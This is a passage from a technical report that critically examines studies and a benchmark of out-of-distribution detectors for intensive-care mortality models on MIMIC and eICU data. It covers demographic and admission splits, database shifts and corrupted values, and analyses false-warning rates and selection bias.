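A detector can't be blamed for missing a group that doesn't differ from the training patients. To rule this out, Ulmer and colleagues compared each column's average in the withheld group with its average in the remaining training patients, using Welch's t-test:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂)/√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where x̄, s and n are the average, standard deviation and number of patients in each group. They reported the share of columns with p < 0.01, which in large groups means that t is above about 2.58 or below −2.58. A script in the published code, Pacmed Labs' *ehr ood detection*, runs this check.

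| Withheld group | Columns that differ, MIMIC-III | Columns that differ, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 31.5% | 49.7% |
| Men | 29.9% | 49.7% |
| White patients | 33.0% | 51.7% |
| Black patients | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Elective admissions | 64.5% | 81.3% |
| Emergency or urgent admissions | 59.4% | 61.7% |
| Acute renal failure | 57.1% | 75.3% |
| Epilepsy or convulsions | 40.5% | 59.9% |
| Hypertension with complications | 51.4% | 38.6% |
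| Thyroid disorders | 39.1% | 39.0% |
| Newborns | 69.9% | – |

A column can pass with a tiny difference, so these shares can be large even when the differences are small. With 9,510 women and 8,140 men, a gap of about 0.04 standard deviations is enough. If average heart rate has a standard deviation of 15 beats a minute, that gap is 0.6 beats a minute. Using that column alone to tell women from men would give an AUROC of about 51%.

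Many such columns together could be more informative. In MIMIC-III, 185 columns passed for women. If each differed by the minimum of 0.04 standard deviations and all 588 columns were independent, the likelihood ratio would reach an AUROC of 65%, but the squared distance from the average patient would reach only 50.2%. Some of the actual differences are larger than the minimum, but the columns are far from independent. They summarise 14 variables, and a sex difference in blood glucose alone could make up to 42 columns pass.

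The share of columns that pass also depends on the number of patients. In eICU, the gap a column needs to pass for women falls to about 0.03 standard deviations. A column whose true difference would pass half the time in MIMIC-III would pass about 81% of the time in eICU, so some of the rise in the women's share from 31% to 50% may come from the larger sample alone. The hypertension group is smaller in eICU, with about 450 stays against 2,274 in MIMIC-III. This doubles the required gap from 0.06 to 0.12 standard deviations, and the group's share fell from 51% to 39%.

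Even within MIMIC-III, the share depends on which group is withheld. Every stay is either elective or emergency, so withholding either group compares the same two populations, yet the shares are 64.5% and 59.4%. They probably differ because the test used the whole withheld group but only the training part of the other, which changes the sample sizes.

The test can also miss differences because it compares only averages. If a withheld group had the same averages as the training patients but less variation, as in example (c), about 1% of columns would pass by chance. The likelihood ratio could still separate the two groups with an AUROC of 78%.

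Unsurprisingly, then, the share of columns that differ predicts detection poorly. Ulmer and colleagues note that newborns had both the highest share in MIMIC-III and the only successful detection. But elective admissions in eICU had a higher share, 81.3%, and the detectors still failed. On a two-dimensional map of the eICU records, these patients appeared scattered among the others. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that detection depends on which columns differ as well as how many. A classifier trained on labelled records from both groups would have been a better check, since its AUROC can be compared directly with the detector's.

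### Every withheld group leaves a different training set

Withholding emergency patients removes 87% of the MIMIC-III stays. The prediction model then trains on about 2,000 stays with about 70 deaths, instead of 14,800 stays with nearly 2,000 deaths. The data has 588 columns, which is more than eight for each remaining death. Withholding epilepsy patients leaves the training set almost intact, so a difference between the results for the two groups could come from the patients, the amount of training data, or both.

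The training procedure probably makes this worse. Ulmer and colleagues chose one set of model settings per database and trained for at most ten passes through the data. With the same batch size, a model trained only on elective patients takes about a seventh as many steps as one trained on all patients. The test also becomes less precise, because only about 430 elective patients remain as the ID test group. The formula for sampling luck gives a standard error under chance of about 1.4 percentage points, even if all 18,299 emergency stays are scored.

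The bias could go in either direction. A small training set makes the fitted density and the predictions noisier for everyone, which should push a detector's AUROC towards 50%. But networks trained on few deaths may disagree most about the sickest patients. Because emergency patients are sicker than elective ones, that disagreement would look like successful detection even though it came from the shortage of data.

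This may have happened in the earlier study. Meijerink and colleagues found that emergency patients were the group their ensembles detected most clearly, whereas Ulmer and colleagues found detection barely better than guessing on the same stays. Both used entropy, which normally rises with predicted risk for patients below 50%. Meijerink and colleagues, however, gave deaths extra weight in training, in proportion to how rare they were. Here is what that does to an elective patient with a true risk of 2% and an emergency patient with a true risk of 8%, if the model otherwise estimates risk perfectly:

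| Model trained on | Odds multiplied by | Predicted risk, elective patient | Predicted risk, emergency patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients | 5.8 | 11% | 33% |
| Elective patients | 28 | 37% | 71% |

In the first row, the elective patient's prediction is further from 50% and so has lower entropy, which matches the finding that elective patients looked less uncertain than the test set. In the second row, the emergency patient's prediction is further from 50%, so predicted risk alone would put the AUROC below chance. Something else must have raised the entropy of emergency patients. A plausible cause is disagreement among networks trained on only about 70 deaths, because averaging conflicting predictions pulls them towards 50%. Neither paper tested this.

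Meijerink and colleagues concluded, encouragingly, that ensembles tended to be less certain about groups for which they predicted death less accurately. Their main examples are emergency and elective admissions, but the model for emergency patients also had the least data, which may explain the result. Ulmer and colleagues also use emergency admissions to illustrate the danger of undetected OOD patients, because the models predicted their deaths less accurately, but limited data may explain that result too.

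As a control, researchers could cut the emergency training set to 2,000 stays with 70 deaths before withholding elective patients. The two models would then be trained on different patients but the same number of stays. Researchers could also train on a small random sample of all stays to see how much mortality prediction worsens when no group is missing. Spathis and Hyland (2022) varied the amount of training data for a mortality model. They also found that adding data from the out-of-distribution setting brought no significant improvement, which suggests that a group's absence from training isn't always why predictions for that group are worse.

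The results for sex are the least affected by a shortage of data. Withholding women leaves 8,140 stays and withholding men leaves 6,660, with about a thousand deaths either way, so a shortage can't easily explain why detection was near chance.

The eICU results have a different problem, because only 2.8% of stays there are labelled as emergency admissions and 17.1% as elective, leaving about 80% with neither label. Many of the unlabelled patients presumably also arrived unplanned, and they stayed in the training data. Withholding "emergency admissions" therefore removes a small, perhaps unusual subset of eICU patients, but nearly all patients in MIMIC-III.

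### What later studies kept and changed

Ulmer and colleagues also tested corrupted values and patients from the other database, and density-based detectors again did best. Zadorozhny and colleagues cited these results when they advised hospitals to prefer density-based detectors to prediction uncertainty. The later proof by Ulmer and Cinà helps to explain the failures on corrupted values but does little to explain those on withheld groups.

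Later work supports the finding more than the advice based on it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues confirmed that near-OOD detection is still an open problem, but they found that post-hoc detectors can compete with density-based ones, particularly when they measure distances inside the network. The 2020 comparison did not include these distance-based post-hoc detectors, so it could show only that confidence and disagreement scores performed poorly, not that all scores based on the prediction model did.

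Ulmer and colleagues had also hoped that density models designed for mixed tables, such as HI-VAE, would detect the groups that PPCA and the autoencoder missed, but HI-VAE's erratic results in the later benchmark did not support this. That benchmark again withheld patient groups, and the size of its training set still varied with the split. Its test of sex trained only on women, so it lacked the check that Meijerink and colleagues got from withholding each sex in turn.

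## A benchmark of 24 detectors on demographic and admission splits

Azizmalayeri and colleagues released their benchmark as a preprint in 2023, and the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* published it in 2025. The figures below come from the preprint.

### Two cohorts and eight splits

Besides the 54,826 eICU patients, the benchmark uses 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, of whom 12.57% died in hospital. The prediction task and the summary columns are the same as in the earlier studies. The eICU table has 14 monitored variables plus sex, age, ethnicity, height and weight, while the MIMIC-IV table has nine plus sex, age, type of admission and first care unit. The MIMIC-IV table lacks the Glasgow coma scale and the concentration of oxygen the patient breathes in, which may be one reason mortality prediction was worse on that dataset.

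Each of the 17 post-hoc detectors ran on three kinds of network: a plain feed-forward network, a residual network (ResNet, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input) and the FT-Transformer. These 51 pairings and the seven density-based detectors make up the 58 combinations. The transformer predicted death best, with an AUROC of 89.1% in eICU and 80.1% in MIMIC-IV, compared with 85.7% and 75.6% for the plain network.

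For each split, Azizmalayeri and colleagues chose one group as ID and treated everyone else as OOD. In eICU, the ID groups were women, patients over 70, patients recorded as Caucasian, and patients recorded as African American. In MIMIC-IV, they were women, patients over 70, patients admitted for surgery on the same day, and patients whose first unit was the cardiovascular unit. Ulmer and colleagues had mostly removed one group and trained on everyone else. Training on one group can make the ID population narrow and the OOD population very mixed, which affects how easy the test is.

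### The remaining post-hoc detectors

Nine of the 17 post-hoc detectors appeared earlier in this report: maximum softmax probability, temperature scaling, ODIN, energy, and the five that measure distances inside the network. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' paper on extreme activations summarises the other eight, which use the network's outputs or internal features in different ways.

| Method | Basis of the novelty score |
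|---|---|
| Maximum logit | The larger of the two logits, with its sign reversed |
| KL matching (KLM) | Distance between the patient's predicted probabilities and the average probabilities for a predicted outcome |
| OpenMax | Probability of an extra class meaning "neither known outcome" |
| Gram matrices | Whether products of internal features leave the range found in training |
| GradNorm | Size of the gradient between the prediction and an even 50:50 split; smaller means more novel |
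| ReAct | Energy, after capping large internal features |
| DICE | Energy, after dropping weights that contribute little |
| ASH | Energy, after removing most of the patient's internal feature values |

Most of these still depend heavily on predicted risk. If the two logits are equal in size and opposite in sign, the maximum logit ranks patients exactly as maximum softmax probability does. On the plain network, maximum logit, maximum softmax probability, temperature scaling, ODIN and energy scored within 0.3 points of each other on all eight splits.

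KLM also uses only the predicted probabilities, but it often ranks patients in the opposite order from the other confidence scores. Suppose patients whom the model expects to survive have an average predicted risk of 8%. A patient at exactly 8% gets a KLM score of zero, one at 1% gets 0.05 and one at 30% gets 0.21. Predicted risks are skewed, so most of these patients are below the average, and among them a lower risk gives a higher score. That would explain why KLM's AUROC tends to be below 50% when those of the other confidence scores are above it, and vice versa. With the cardiovascular unit as ID and the plain network, for example, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 66.0% and KLM had 46.1%.

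The Gram-matrix detector had an FPR95 of 100.0% on several splits, although random scoring gives about 95%. Tied scores are the likely cause. A patient whose features all stay within the training range probably scores zero. If more than 5% of OOD patients score zero, the threshold has to drop to zero to catch 95% of them, and the software then flags every patient.

### Close to chance on sex and age

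The table gives AUROCs for six of the 58 combinations and the range across all 58. MDS is the Mahalanobis distance score, KNN is the nearest-neighbour score, and MSP is the maximum softmax probability.

| ID group | AE | Flow | PPCA | MDS, plain network | KNN, transformer | MSP, plain network | All 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU: women | 51.0% | 48.6% | 51.2% | 48.8% | 52.7% | 52.2% | 42.9–55.1% |
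| eICU: over 70 | 50.0% | 49.7% | 51.3% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 46.3% | 44.4–51.7% |
| eICU: Caucasian | 55.1% | 61.1% | 59.1% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 47.1% | 44.3–61.1% |
| eICU: African American | 47.4% | 48.3% | 48.1% | 45.4% | 53.1% | 56.8% | 45.1–56.9% |
| MIMIC-IV: women | 50.2% | 48.2% | 50.4% | 51.5% | 48.8% | 47.1% | 46.3–52.1% |
| MIMIC-IV: over 70 | 56.8% | 51.6% | 56.8% | 53.8% | 51.7% | 52.4% | 47.1–57.0% |
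| MIMIC-IV: same-day surgery | 63.1% | 44.0% | 61.4% | 60.8% | 63.3% | 57.2% | 42.6–63.3% |
| MIMIC-IV: cardiovascular unit | 79.4% | 31.8% | 75.1% | 68.0% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 31.8–79.7% |

In the doctoral thesis *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, which draws on the benchmark, Azizmalayeri (2026) writes that current methods catch obvious cases but detect subtler shifts poorly. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the poor near-OOD results might come from a large overlap between ID and OOD patients, in which case no detector could have done much better.

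For sex in eICU, however, overlap can't be the main reason, because the inputs include height. In the general population, men are about 13 cm taller than women on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 cm within each sex, so a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman about 90% of the time. Intensive-care staff often estimate height by eye, which may lower this figure in eICU, but it would have to be far lower to match the 55.1% that the best of the 58 combinations reached.

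The detectors probably miss the difference because it lies in one column out of nearly 600. The average man is 1.86 standard deviations taller than the average woman, which adds about 3.4 to his squared distance from her. With 590 independent columns, that squared distance varies among women with a standard deviation of about 34, so even a detector using the women's exact distribution would have an AUROC of only about 53%. This estimate is rough because the real columns are correlated, but it is close to the 53.1% for local outlier factor (LOF) and the 51.2% for PPCA. Post-hoc detectors have the additional problem that a mortality model may make little use of height.

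The MIMIC-IV table contains neither height nor weight, and no combination there exceeded 52.1% for sex. Overlap between men's and women's records could explain this result. A classifier trained on records labelled by sex would show whether they overlap in each of the two tables.

The age splits are difficult because patients aged 69 and 71 can be in the same condition, yet the test counts the younger one as OOD. In eICU, none of the 58 combinations exceeded 51.7%, and confidence scores on the plain network were mostly around 46%. Because these scores depend on predicted risk, they would produce this result if the younger patients had somewhat lower predicted risks than the over-70s. In MIMIC-IV, the AE, VAE and PPCA reached about 57%.

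### Easier splits by admission

Same-day surgical patients arrive at the hospital on the day of a planned operation. When they were the ID group, the AE scored 63.1% and KNN on the transformer scored 63.3%. The highest near-OOD result in the benchmark was 79.7%, which the VAE reached with the cardiovascular unit as the ID group.

These two ID groups are fairly uniform, and both probably contain many patients recovering as expected from planned surgery. The OOD patients include people with sepsis, strokes, injuries and other conditions. Their measurements are likely to be more extreme and more varied, which raises an autoencoder's reconstruction error. They are also likely to be sicker, which raises a mortality model's uncertainty score. So a detector could do well on these splits partly because the OOD patients are sicker and more varied, and not only because they are unfamiliar.

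Swapping the groups would help distinguish these explanations, because the AUROC of a score that mainly reflects severity or variety would then fall below 50%. The benchmark doesn't do this for either admission group, but its two ethnic splits come close to such a swap.

### When the ethnic groups change places

The AE, PPCA and flow all scored above 50% when Caucasian patients were ID and below 50% when African American patients were ID. With the same switch, the detector based on the plain network's confidence scores rose from about 47% to about 57%.

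Suppose a detector ranks patients in the same order whichever group it was trained on. If it ranks a random patient from group B above a random patient from group A 55% of the time, its AUROC is 55% when A is ID and B is OOD, and 45% when the groups are swapped. The average is 50%. A detector that responds to unfamiliarity should score above 50% in both directions, so the average of the two AUROCs is a rough measure of how much unfamiliarity it finds.

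| Detector | Caucasian as ID | African American as ID | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AE | 55.1% | 47.4% | 51.3% |
| PPCA | 59.1% | 48.1% | 53.6% |
| Flow | 61.1% | 48.3% | 54.7% |
| MDS, plain network | 56.8% | 45.4% | 51.1% |
| MDS, transformer | 58.5% | 52.0% | 55.3% |
| ViM, transformer | 57.3% | 53.7% | 55.5% |
| MSP, plain network | 47.1% | 56.8% | 52.0% |

For the AE and for MDS on the plain network, the averages are only about a point above chance, so most of the apparent detection in the first column disappears. This fits a difference in spread better than novelty. If non-Caucasian patients' records vary slightly more, a density-based detector will tend to score them higher whichever group it learned from. With 20 independent features and equal averages, a standard deviation only 3% larger in one group gives an AUROC of 55% in one direction and 45% in the other.

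This explanation is an inference from the published AUROCs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues didn't propose it, and nobody has tested it by comparing the spread of the two groups' records. The two splits also aren't exact reverses of each other. When Caucasian patients are ID, the OOD group includes Hispanic, Asian and Native American patients as well as African American ones. When African American patients are ID, the OOD group is mostly Caucasian.

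Sampling error may explain some of the scores below 50%. African Americans make up roughly a tenth of eICU patients. If the researchers kept 15% of them for testing, the ID test group had about 800 patients, and the standard error for a detector performing at chance was about one percentage point. PPCA's 48.1% is then less than two standard errors below 50%, while the 45.4% for MDS is more than four below. The evidence for a complete reversal is therefore stronger for MDS on the plain network than for PPCA or the flow.

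Spread can't explain every result either, because MDS, KNN and virtual-logit matching (ViM) had AUROCs above 50% in both directions on the transformer. They probably did detect some unfamiliarity, but an AUROC of about 55% is a weak basis for a warning.

Differences in predicted risk may separately explain the results for confidence scores. In MIMIC-III, Black patients died less often than White patients. If predicted risks in eICU differ in the same direction, perhaps because the Caucasian patients are older, a mortality model will be more certain that African American patients will survive. Maximum softmax probability would then rank African American patients as more typical whichever group the model was trained on. Its AUROC would be below 50% when they are the group to be detected and above 50% when Caucasian patients are, which matches the observed results.

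### Warnings per thousand patients

A hospital would see the effect of these results in the warnings it receives. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, 900 of them ID and 100 OOD, and the hospital sets the detector's threshold to catch 95 of the 100 OOD patients.

| ID group and detector | AUROC | FPR95 | ID patients flagged | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50% | 95% | 855 | 10.0% |
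| eICU women, MSP on transformer | 55.1% | 93.8% | 844 | 10.1% |
| eICU Caucasian, KNN on ResNet | 59.2% | 88.3% | 795 | 10.7% |
| Same-day surgery, AE | 63.1% | 94.0% | 846 | 10.1% |
| Same-day surgery, ViM on transformer | 62.5% | 89.6% | 806 | 10.5% |
| Cardiovascular unit, VAE | 79.7% | 71.9% | 647 | 12.8% |

With the AE and same-day surgery, the software would flag 941 of the 1,000 patients. A doctor would learn almost nothing from a warning, because 10.1% of flagged patients are OOD compared with 10% of all patients. A doctor would learn only slightly more from the absence of a warning, because five of the 59 unflagged patients (8.5%) are OOD.

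The AE's FPR95 is worse than its AUROC suggests. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 63.1% would give an FPR95 of about 88%, not 94%. An FPR95 of 94% means that the lowest-scoring 5% of OOD patients fall in the same range as roughly the lowest-scoring 6% of ID patients, so the AE can hardly distinguish the two groups there. Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that detectors with a relatively high AUROC mostly had a relatively low FPR95, but this split has clear exceptions. For example, KLM on the plain network had an AUROC of only 48.5%, yet its FPR95 of 91.9% was lower than the AE's.

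A stricter threshold would suit the AE better. Under the bell-curve assumption, a threshold that flags 5% of ID patients would catch about 12% of OOD patients. Per 1,000 patients, 100 of them OOD, that would give 45 false warnings and 12 correct ones, so about one warning in five would be correct. The true figure may be somewhat better, because if the AE performs so poorly at low thresholds, it must perform better at higher ones to reach its AUROC. But the other 88 OOD patients would get a prediction without a warning, which a doctor might find reassuring.

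For the cardiovascular unit, under the same assumption, the VAE gives 45 false warnings and about 32 correct ones per 1,000 patients. That could be useful if a hospital had the staff to review all 77 flagged patients and accepted missing two-thirds of the unfamiliar ones.

The ratio of false to correct warnings depends as much on the share of OOD patients as on the detector. If 10 in 1,000 patients were OOD, the VAE would produce about 50 false warnings for every 3 correct ones at that stricter threshold.

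### A rule on a recorded field

A hospital could identify all eight OOD groups without a detector, because sex, age, ethnicity, type of admission and first care unit are fields in the databases. Software could compare the relevant field with the model's training group and flag every mismatch. Apart from errors in the field, this rule would have an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of zero.

The benchmark's published list of inputs includes these fields, but the flow's results suggest that the field defining each split was left out of the table for that split. If the sex column had stayed in a table of women, it would have held the same value in every row, and the flow would have learned an expected value mᵢ with almost no spread sᵢ. Dividing by that tiny spread would have given men enormous scores and produced an AUROC close to 100%. The flow's AUROC was 48.6% in eICU and 48.2% in MIMIC-IV. The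 AE's results alone couldn't have shown whether the field was left out, because one badly reconstructed column among hundreds adds little to the total error.

Fields related to the one that defined the split may have stayed in the inputs, as height did in eICU. The MIMIC-IV inputs include both type of admission and first care unit, which are related because many heart operations are planned. If type of admission remained in the table when the cardiovascular unit was ID, detectors could have used this administrative label to help find the other patients. The 79.7% would then overstate what can be learned from physiology. Repeating the split with only the monitored variables would show how much the label contributed.

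Rules don't work when the field they check is missing or unreliable. A mortality model that receives only vital signs and laboratory values has no record of how a patient was admitted. Hospitals also use the same label differently, as the rarity of emergency labels in eICU suggests. No field exists for a difference nobody anticipated, such as a new disease, a new sedation protocol or a laboratory machine that reads slightly high.

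Combinations of fields are a further difficulty. A table with two sexes, five age bands, nine care units and nine types of admission would have 810 combinations, with an average of about 22 of the 18,180 MIMIC-IV patients in each. Many combinations would have few or no patients, so a rule that flagged every unfamiliar one would flag some ordinary patients.

These are the cases a hospital would want a detector for, and they can be harder or easier to detect than the differences in sex or ethnicity that researchers use as a stand-in. A new disease might change a patient's measurements much more than sex does, while a slightly miscalibrated machine might change them less.

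Whether a hospital should flag an unfamiliar group depends on where it plans to use the model. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two situations. If a hospital uses the model on the population it was built for, poor predictions for OOD patients may matter less, particularly if a detector flags those patients. If a hospital adopts the model for a new population, those patients are part of the group it has to treat, and it needs to know how accurate the model is for them. A hospital that trained its model on women and now admits men is in the second situation, and warnings alone wouldn't be enough.

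Such a hospital could train a classifier to separate new records from old ones. Azizmalayeri and colleagues call this a membership model and recommend an autoencoder instead. It needs only the original development data, so one trained copy can serve many hospitals. It can also capture non-linear relationships that the usual logistic regression misses. They also object that a membership model emphasizes whatever best separates the two datasets rather than their overall resemblance.

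That last property would be an advantage for the withheld groups in the benchmark. If the columns included height, even a logistic regression would quickly learn that men are taller than women, while the autoencoder's AUROC for the same patients was 51.0%. An autoencoder can still sort patients by how unusual their records are overall. But a hospital can't use its scores to conclude that two populations are alike, because a group can differ strongly in a few columns and still have ordinary overall scores.

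### Run-to-run variation

Azizmalayeri and colleagues averaged five runs for the splits by age, first care unit and Caucasian ethnicity, and three for the others. For most detectors, the AUROC changed little between runs. The main exception was HI-VAE, the autoencoder for mixed data types, which averaged 59.0% with a spread of 18.0 points when same-day surgery was ID. A hospital would normally train its detector once, so it could easily get a result anywhere from about 41% to 77%.

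A detector with a stable AUROC can still give a varying number of false warnings. With the cardiovascular unit as ID, the AE's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but its FPR95 averaged 72.7% with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. Within one standard deviation of that average, the hospital with 900 ID patients would get roughly 550 to 760 false warnings. FPR95 depends on the few lowest-scoring OOD patients, so small changes in their scores can move the threshold a long way.

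The reported spreads also leave out some of the uncertainty. The AE's result for sex in MIMIC-IV is 50.2%, with a spread of 0.0 points over three runs. If the test included 1,000 women, random sampling of patients alone would give a standard error of about 0.9 points. The zero spread suggests that all three runs used the same test patients and differed only in the network's starting weights.

Detection scores often varied more between network types than between runs. With the cardiovascular unit as ID, KNN scored 73.3% on the plain network, 57.7% on the ResNet and 78.6% on the transformer, with spreads of 0.9 to 3.2 points across runs. SHE, which compares a patient's features with a stored average pattern, scored 56.7%, 73.0% and 67.5% on the same networks. The ResNet was therefore the worst choice for KNN and the best for SHE. *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*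 found the same problem in image recognition, where detection scores were unstable across three variants of the same networks.

Detectors don't always work better on a model that predicts mortality better. The transformer predicted death best in both databases, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues judged that distance-based detectors gave better results on the ResNet.

### Choosing among 58 combinations

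The detector with the highest of the 58 results varies from split to split. The flow was best when Caucasian patients were the in-distribution group and worst when patients in the cardiovascular unit were. Maximum softmax probability on the transformer tied for the highest result for sex in eICU, at 55.1%, but was within 0.1 points of the lowest for sex in MIMIC-IV, at 46.4%.

The published averages make it easy to test a choice made in advance. For each of the eight splits, the table shows the combination with the highest average AUROC on the other seven and its result on the split left out.

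| ID group left out of the choice | Combination chosen | Its AUROC | Highest of all 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU: women | VAE | 50.7% | 55.1% |
| eICU: over 70 | ViM, transformer | 48.8% | 51.7% |
| eICU: Caucasian | ViM, transformer | 57.3% | 61.1% |
| eICU: African American | VAE | 47.3% | 56.9% |
| MIMIC-IV: women | ViM, transformer | 47.3% | 52.1% |
| MIMIC-IV: over 70 | MDS, transformer | 50.1% | 57.0% |
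| MIMIC-IV: same-day surgery | ViM, transformer | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| MIMIC-IV: cardiovascular unit | PPCA | 75.1% | 79.7% |

On the six splits by sex, age and ethnicity, the combinations chosen in advance average 50.3%. Choosing the best combination after seeing the results gives 55.7%, so nearly all of the apparent success on demographic groups comes from hindsight. Scores on the two admission splits are much higher, at 62.5% and 75.1%.

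Some of the choices were very close. For women in eICU, ViM on the transformer nearly tied with the VAE, and choosing it would have given 53.7% instead of 50.7%. Over all eight splits, ViM, MDS and KNN on the transformer, the VAE, PPCA and the AE average between 56.6% and 57.1%, so the benchmark gives little reason to prefer any one of them.

The benchmark does give a reason to avoid the flow. Its average over the eight near-OOD splits is 47.9%, the lowest of all 58 combinations. This is hard to reconcile with Azizmalayeri and colleagues listing it among the density-based detectors that performed consistently well, an assessment based mainly on the test with patients from another database.

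Even the results for detectors chosen in advance are probably somewhat optimistic, because the seven splits used for each choice come from the same two databases as the eighth, and the ethnic splits share many patients. A hospital choosing a detector for its own patients would have less relevant evidence.

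## Easier tests: other hospitals, corrupted values and treatment-defined groups

A detector might score 50% at separating men from women because their records overlap, or because of a programming error or poor training. To rule out error and poor training, researchers also test detectors on records that clearly differ from the training data. Detectors that were near chance on sex do very well on some of these tests, so they can detect some differences, but it is less clear that they are detecting unusual patients.

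### Patients from another database

Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained detectors on eICU and treated MIMIC-IV patients as OOD, then swapped the databases' roles. They used only sex, age and the nine monitored variables that both databases record.

| Detector | AUROC, eICU as ID | FPR95, eICU as ID | AUROC, MIMIC-IV as ID | FPR95, MIMIC-IV as ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE | 96.5% | 17.5% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
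| PPCA | 96.7% | 15.5% | 99.8% | 0.3% |
| Flow | 100.0% | 0.0% | 87.4% | 35.9% |
| DUE | 73.4% | 80.9% | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| MDS, ResNet | 96.9% | 14.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| MSP, plain network | 51.2% | 94.7% | 13.4% | 99.1% |
| MSP, transformer | 74.3% | 80.4% | 66.1% | 80.2% |

Suppose a hospital trains the AE on MIMIC-IV, and 100 of its next 1,000 patients have records like those in eICU. At the threshold that catches 95 of them, the AE would wrongly flag about two of the other 900. With the two datasets swapped, it would wrongly flag about 158, which is a lot for an AUROC of 96.5%. Still, 38% of its warnings would be correct, compared with about 10% on most of the near-OOD splits.

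Maximum softmax probability (MSP) on the plain network fails badly. With MIMIC-IV as ID, the network assigns higher confidence to a random eICU patient than to a random MIMIC-IV patient 87% of the time, because its confidence can grow as records get further from the training data. The flow's detection is perfect in one direction, but its results vary widely in the other, where its FPR95 had a standard deviation of 39 points over five runs.

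Ulmer and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2020 with MIMIC-III and eICU. PPCA and the autoencoder did best whichever dataset they were trained on. The Bayesian network and the anchored ensemble also did fairly well when trained on MIMIC-III, but not when trained on eICU, so they attributed these two models' success to quirks of the training data and the fitted weights. In the later benchmark, MDS on the ResNet matches the best density-based detectors.

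### What gives the other database away

An AUROC of 99.8% is suspiciously high. By the total variation bound, it means the two databases' distributions overlap by at most about 6%. But both databases contain American adults who spent at least two days in intensive care, and a Boston patient with septic shock must have many physiological counterparts among the patients of 208 other hospitals. Differences in how the hospitals and researchers recorded and processed the data must therefore explain much of the separation.

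The two datasets could differ for several reasons other than the patients themselves. Azizmalayeri and colleagues processed eICU with one published pipeline and MIMIC-IV with another, so identical patients could have ended up with different columns. Of the 378 columns that summarise monitored variables, 63 are measurement counts, which partly reflect staff habits. The blood pressure columns in eICU come from invasive readings, taken through a line in an artery, while the MIMIC-IV labels don't specify the method. An arterial line measures pressure continuously and a cuff only occasionally, so a difference in method could change the counts and the recorded variation.

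Temperature units may also differ between the databases, but a wholesale mix-up is unlikely unless temperatures within eICU are inconsistent too. The eICU variable is called "Temperature (c)" and the MIMIC-IV variable just "Temperature". A normal temperature is 37 °C or 98.6 °F, so with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C, an unconverted Fahrenheit reading would lie 88 standard deviations above the mean. That would probably have let PPCA separate the databases perfectly in both directions, but its FPR95 was 15.5% with eICU as ID.

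Much smaller discrepancies could explain the flow's perfect AUROC. Suppose the eICU pipeline counts readings so that the first and second halves of a stay always add up to the total, while the MIMIC-IV pipeline counts a reading at the midpoint twice. Given two of the counts, the flow can predict the third with almost no spread, so a discrepancy of a single reading produces an enormous novelty score even though it has no clinical importance. Nobody has tested this explanation. Repeating the experiment with one pipeline for both databases, and without the count columns, would show how much the AUROC depends on such discrepancies.

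The mortality models also suggest that the patients in the two databases were not so different. When Ulmer and colleagues mapped both databases in two dimensions, the two sets of patients hardly overlapped. Yet an ordinary network trained on either database predicted death in the other with an AUROC of 87%, slightly above the 84% to 85% it achieved on patients from its own database. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so the predicted risks could still have been too high or too low. But a warning on every patient from the other database would have discouraged doctors from using a ranking that worked. Ulmer and colleagues note that models don't always transfer this well, and urge careful assessment before extending a model to new hospitals.

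Wu and colleagues measured a similar problem in general tabular data. With the same set of labelled examples, 13 of 14 detectors ranked records of known classes as more unusual when they came from new sources, such as new users, than when they came from familiar ones. On a table of gesture recordings, a pretrained model's median confidence was 98% for known classes from familiar sources, 76% for a new class, and 51% for known classes from new sources. If hospital data behave the same way, an ordinary pneumonia patient from a new hospital could trigger a stronger warning than a local patient with a new disease.

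A hospital outside Boston already knows that its patients aren't from the Boston training data, so it doesn't need a detector for that. But a detector that reacts to recording practice could still be useful if, for example, a software update changed the units of a laboratory result.

### Values multiplied by 10, 100 or 1,000

To imitate such errors, Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one column by a fixed factor and tested whether the detectors could distinguish the altered records from the originals. They repeated this with 100 different columns and averaged the results.

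| Detector | eICU, ×10 | eICU, ×100 | eICU, ×1,000 | MIMIC-IV, ×10 | MIMIC-IV, ×100 | MIMIC-IV, ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE | 80.5% | 88.4% | 90.0% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 86.6% |
| LOF | 84.4% | 89.4% | 90.5% | 78.4% | 84.7% | 86.9% |
| MDS, ResNet | 74.4% | 88.9% | 91.3% | 72.4% | 81.8% | 85.4% |
| MSP, plain network | 40.5% | 27.1% | 14.2% | 45.7% | 31.7% | 21.8% |
| MSP, transformer | 50.9% | 55.8% | 71.3% | 48.4% | 49.6% | 62.9% |

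As the error grows, the AE gets better and MSP on the plain network gets worse. Two imaginary patients illustrate why, one with blood glucose half a standard deviation above average and the other half a standard deviation below. Their log-odds of death are −2.2 + 0.4g, where g is glucose in standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the factor multiplies g, while the AE still reconstructs the original value.

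| Factor | MSP score, glucose above average | MSP score, glucose below average | Squared error added in the AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2,450 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 249,500 |

At a factor of 10, the first patient's predicted risk rises from 12% to 45%, which makes the prediction less certain, while the second patient's falls to about 1%, which makes it more certain. The two effects partly cancel, which may be why MSP is only moderately below chance at that factor. At a factor of 100, the model predicts with near certainty that the first patient will die and the second will survive, so both altered records look more typical under MSP than the originals. The AE avoids this problem because its error grows with the square of the distance whichever way the value moves.

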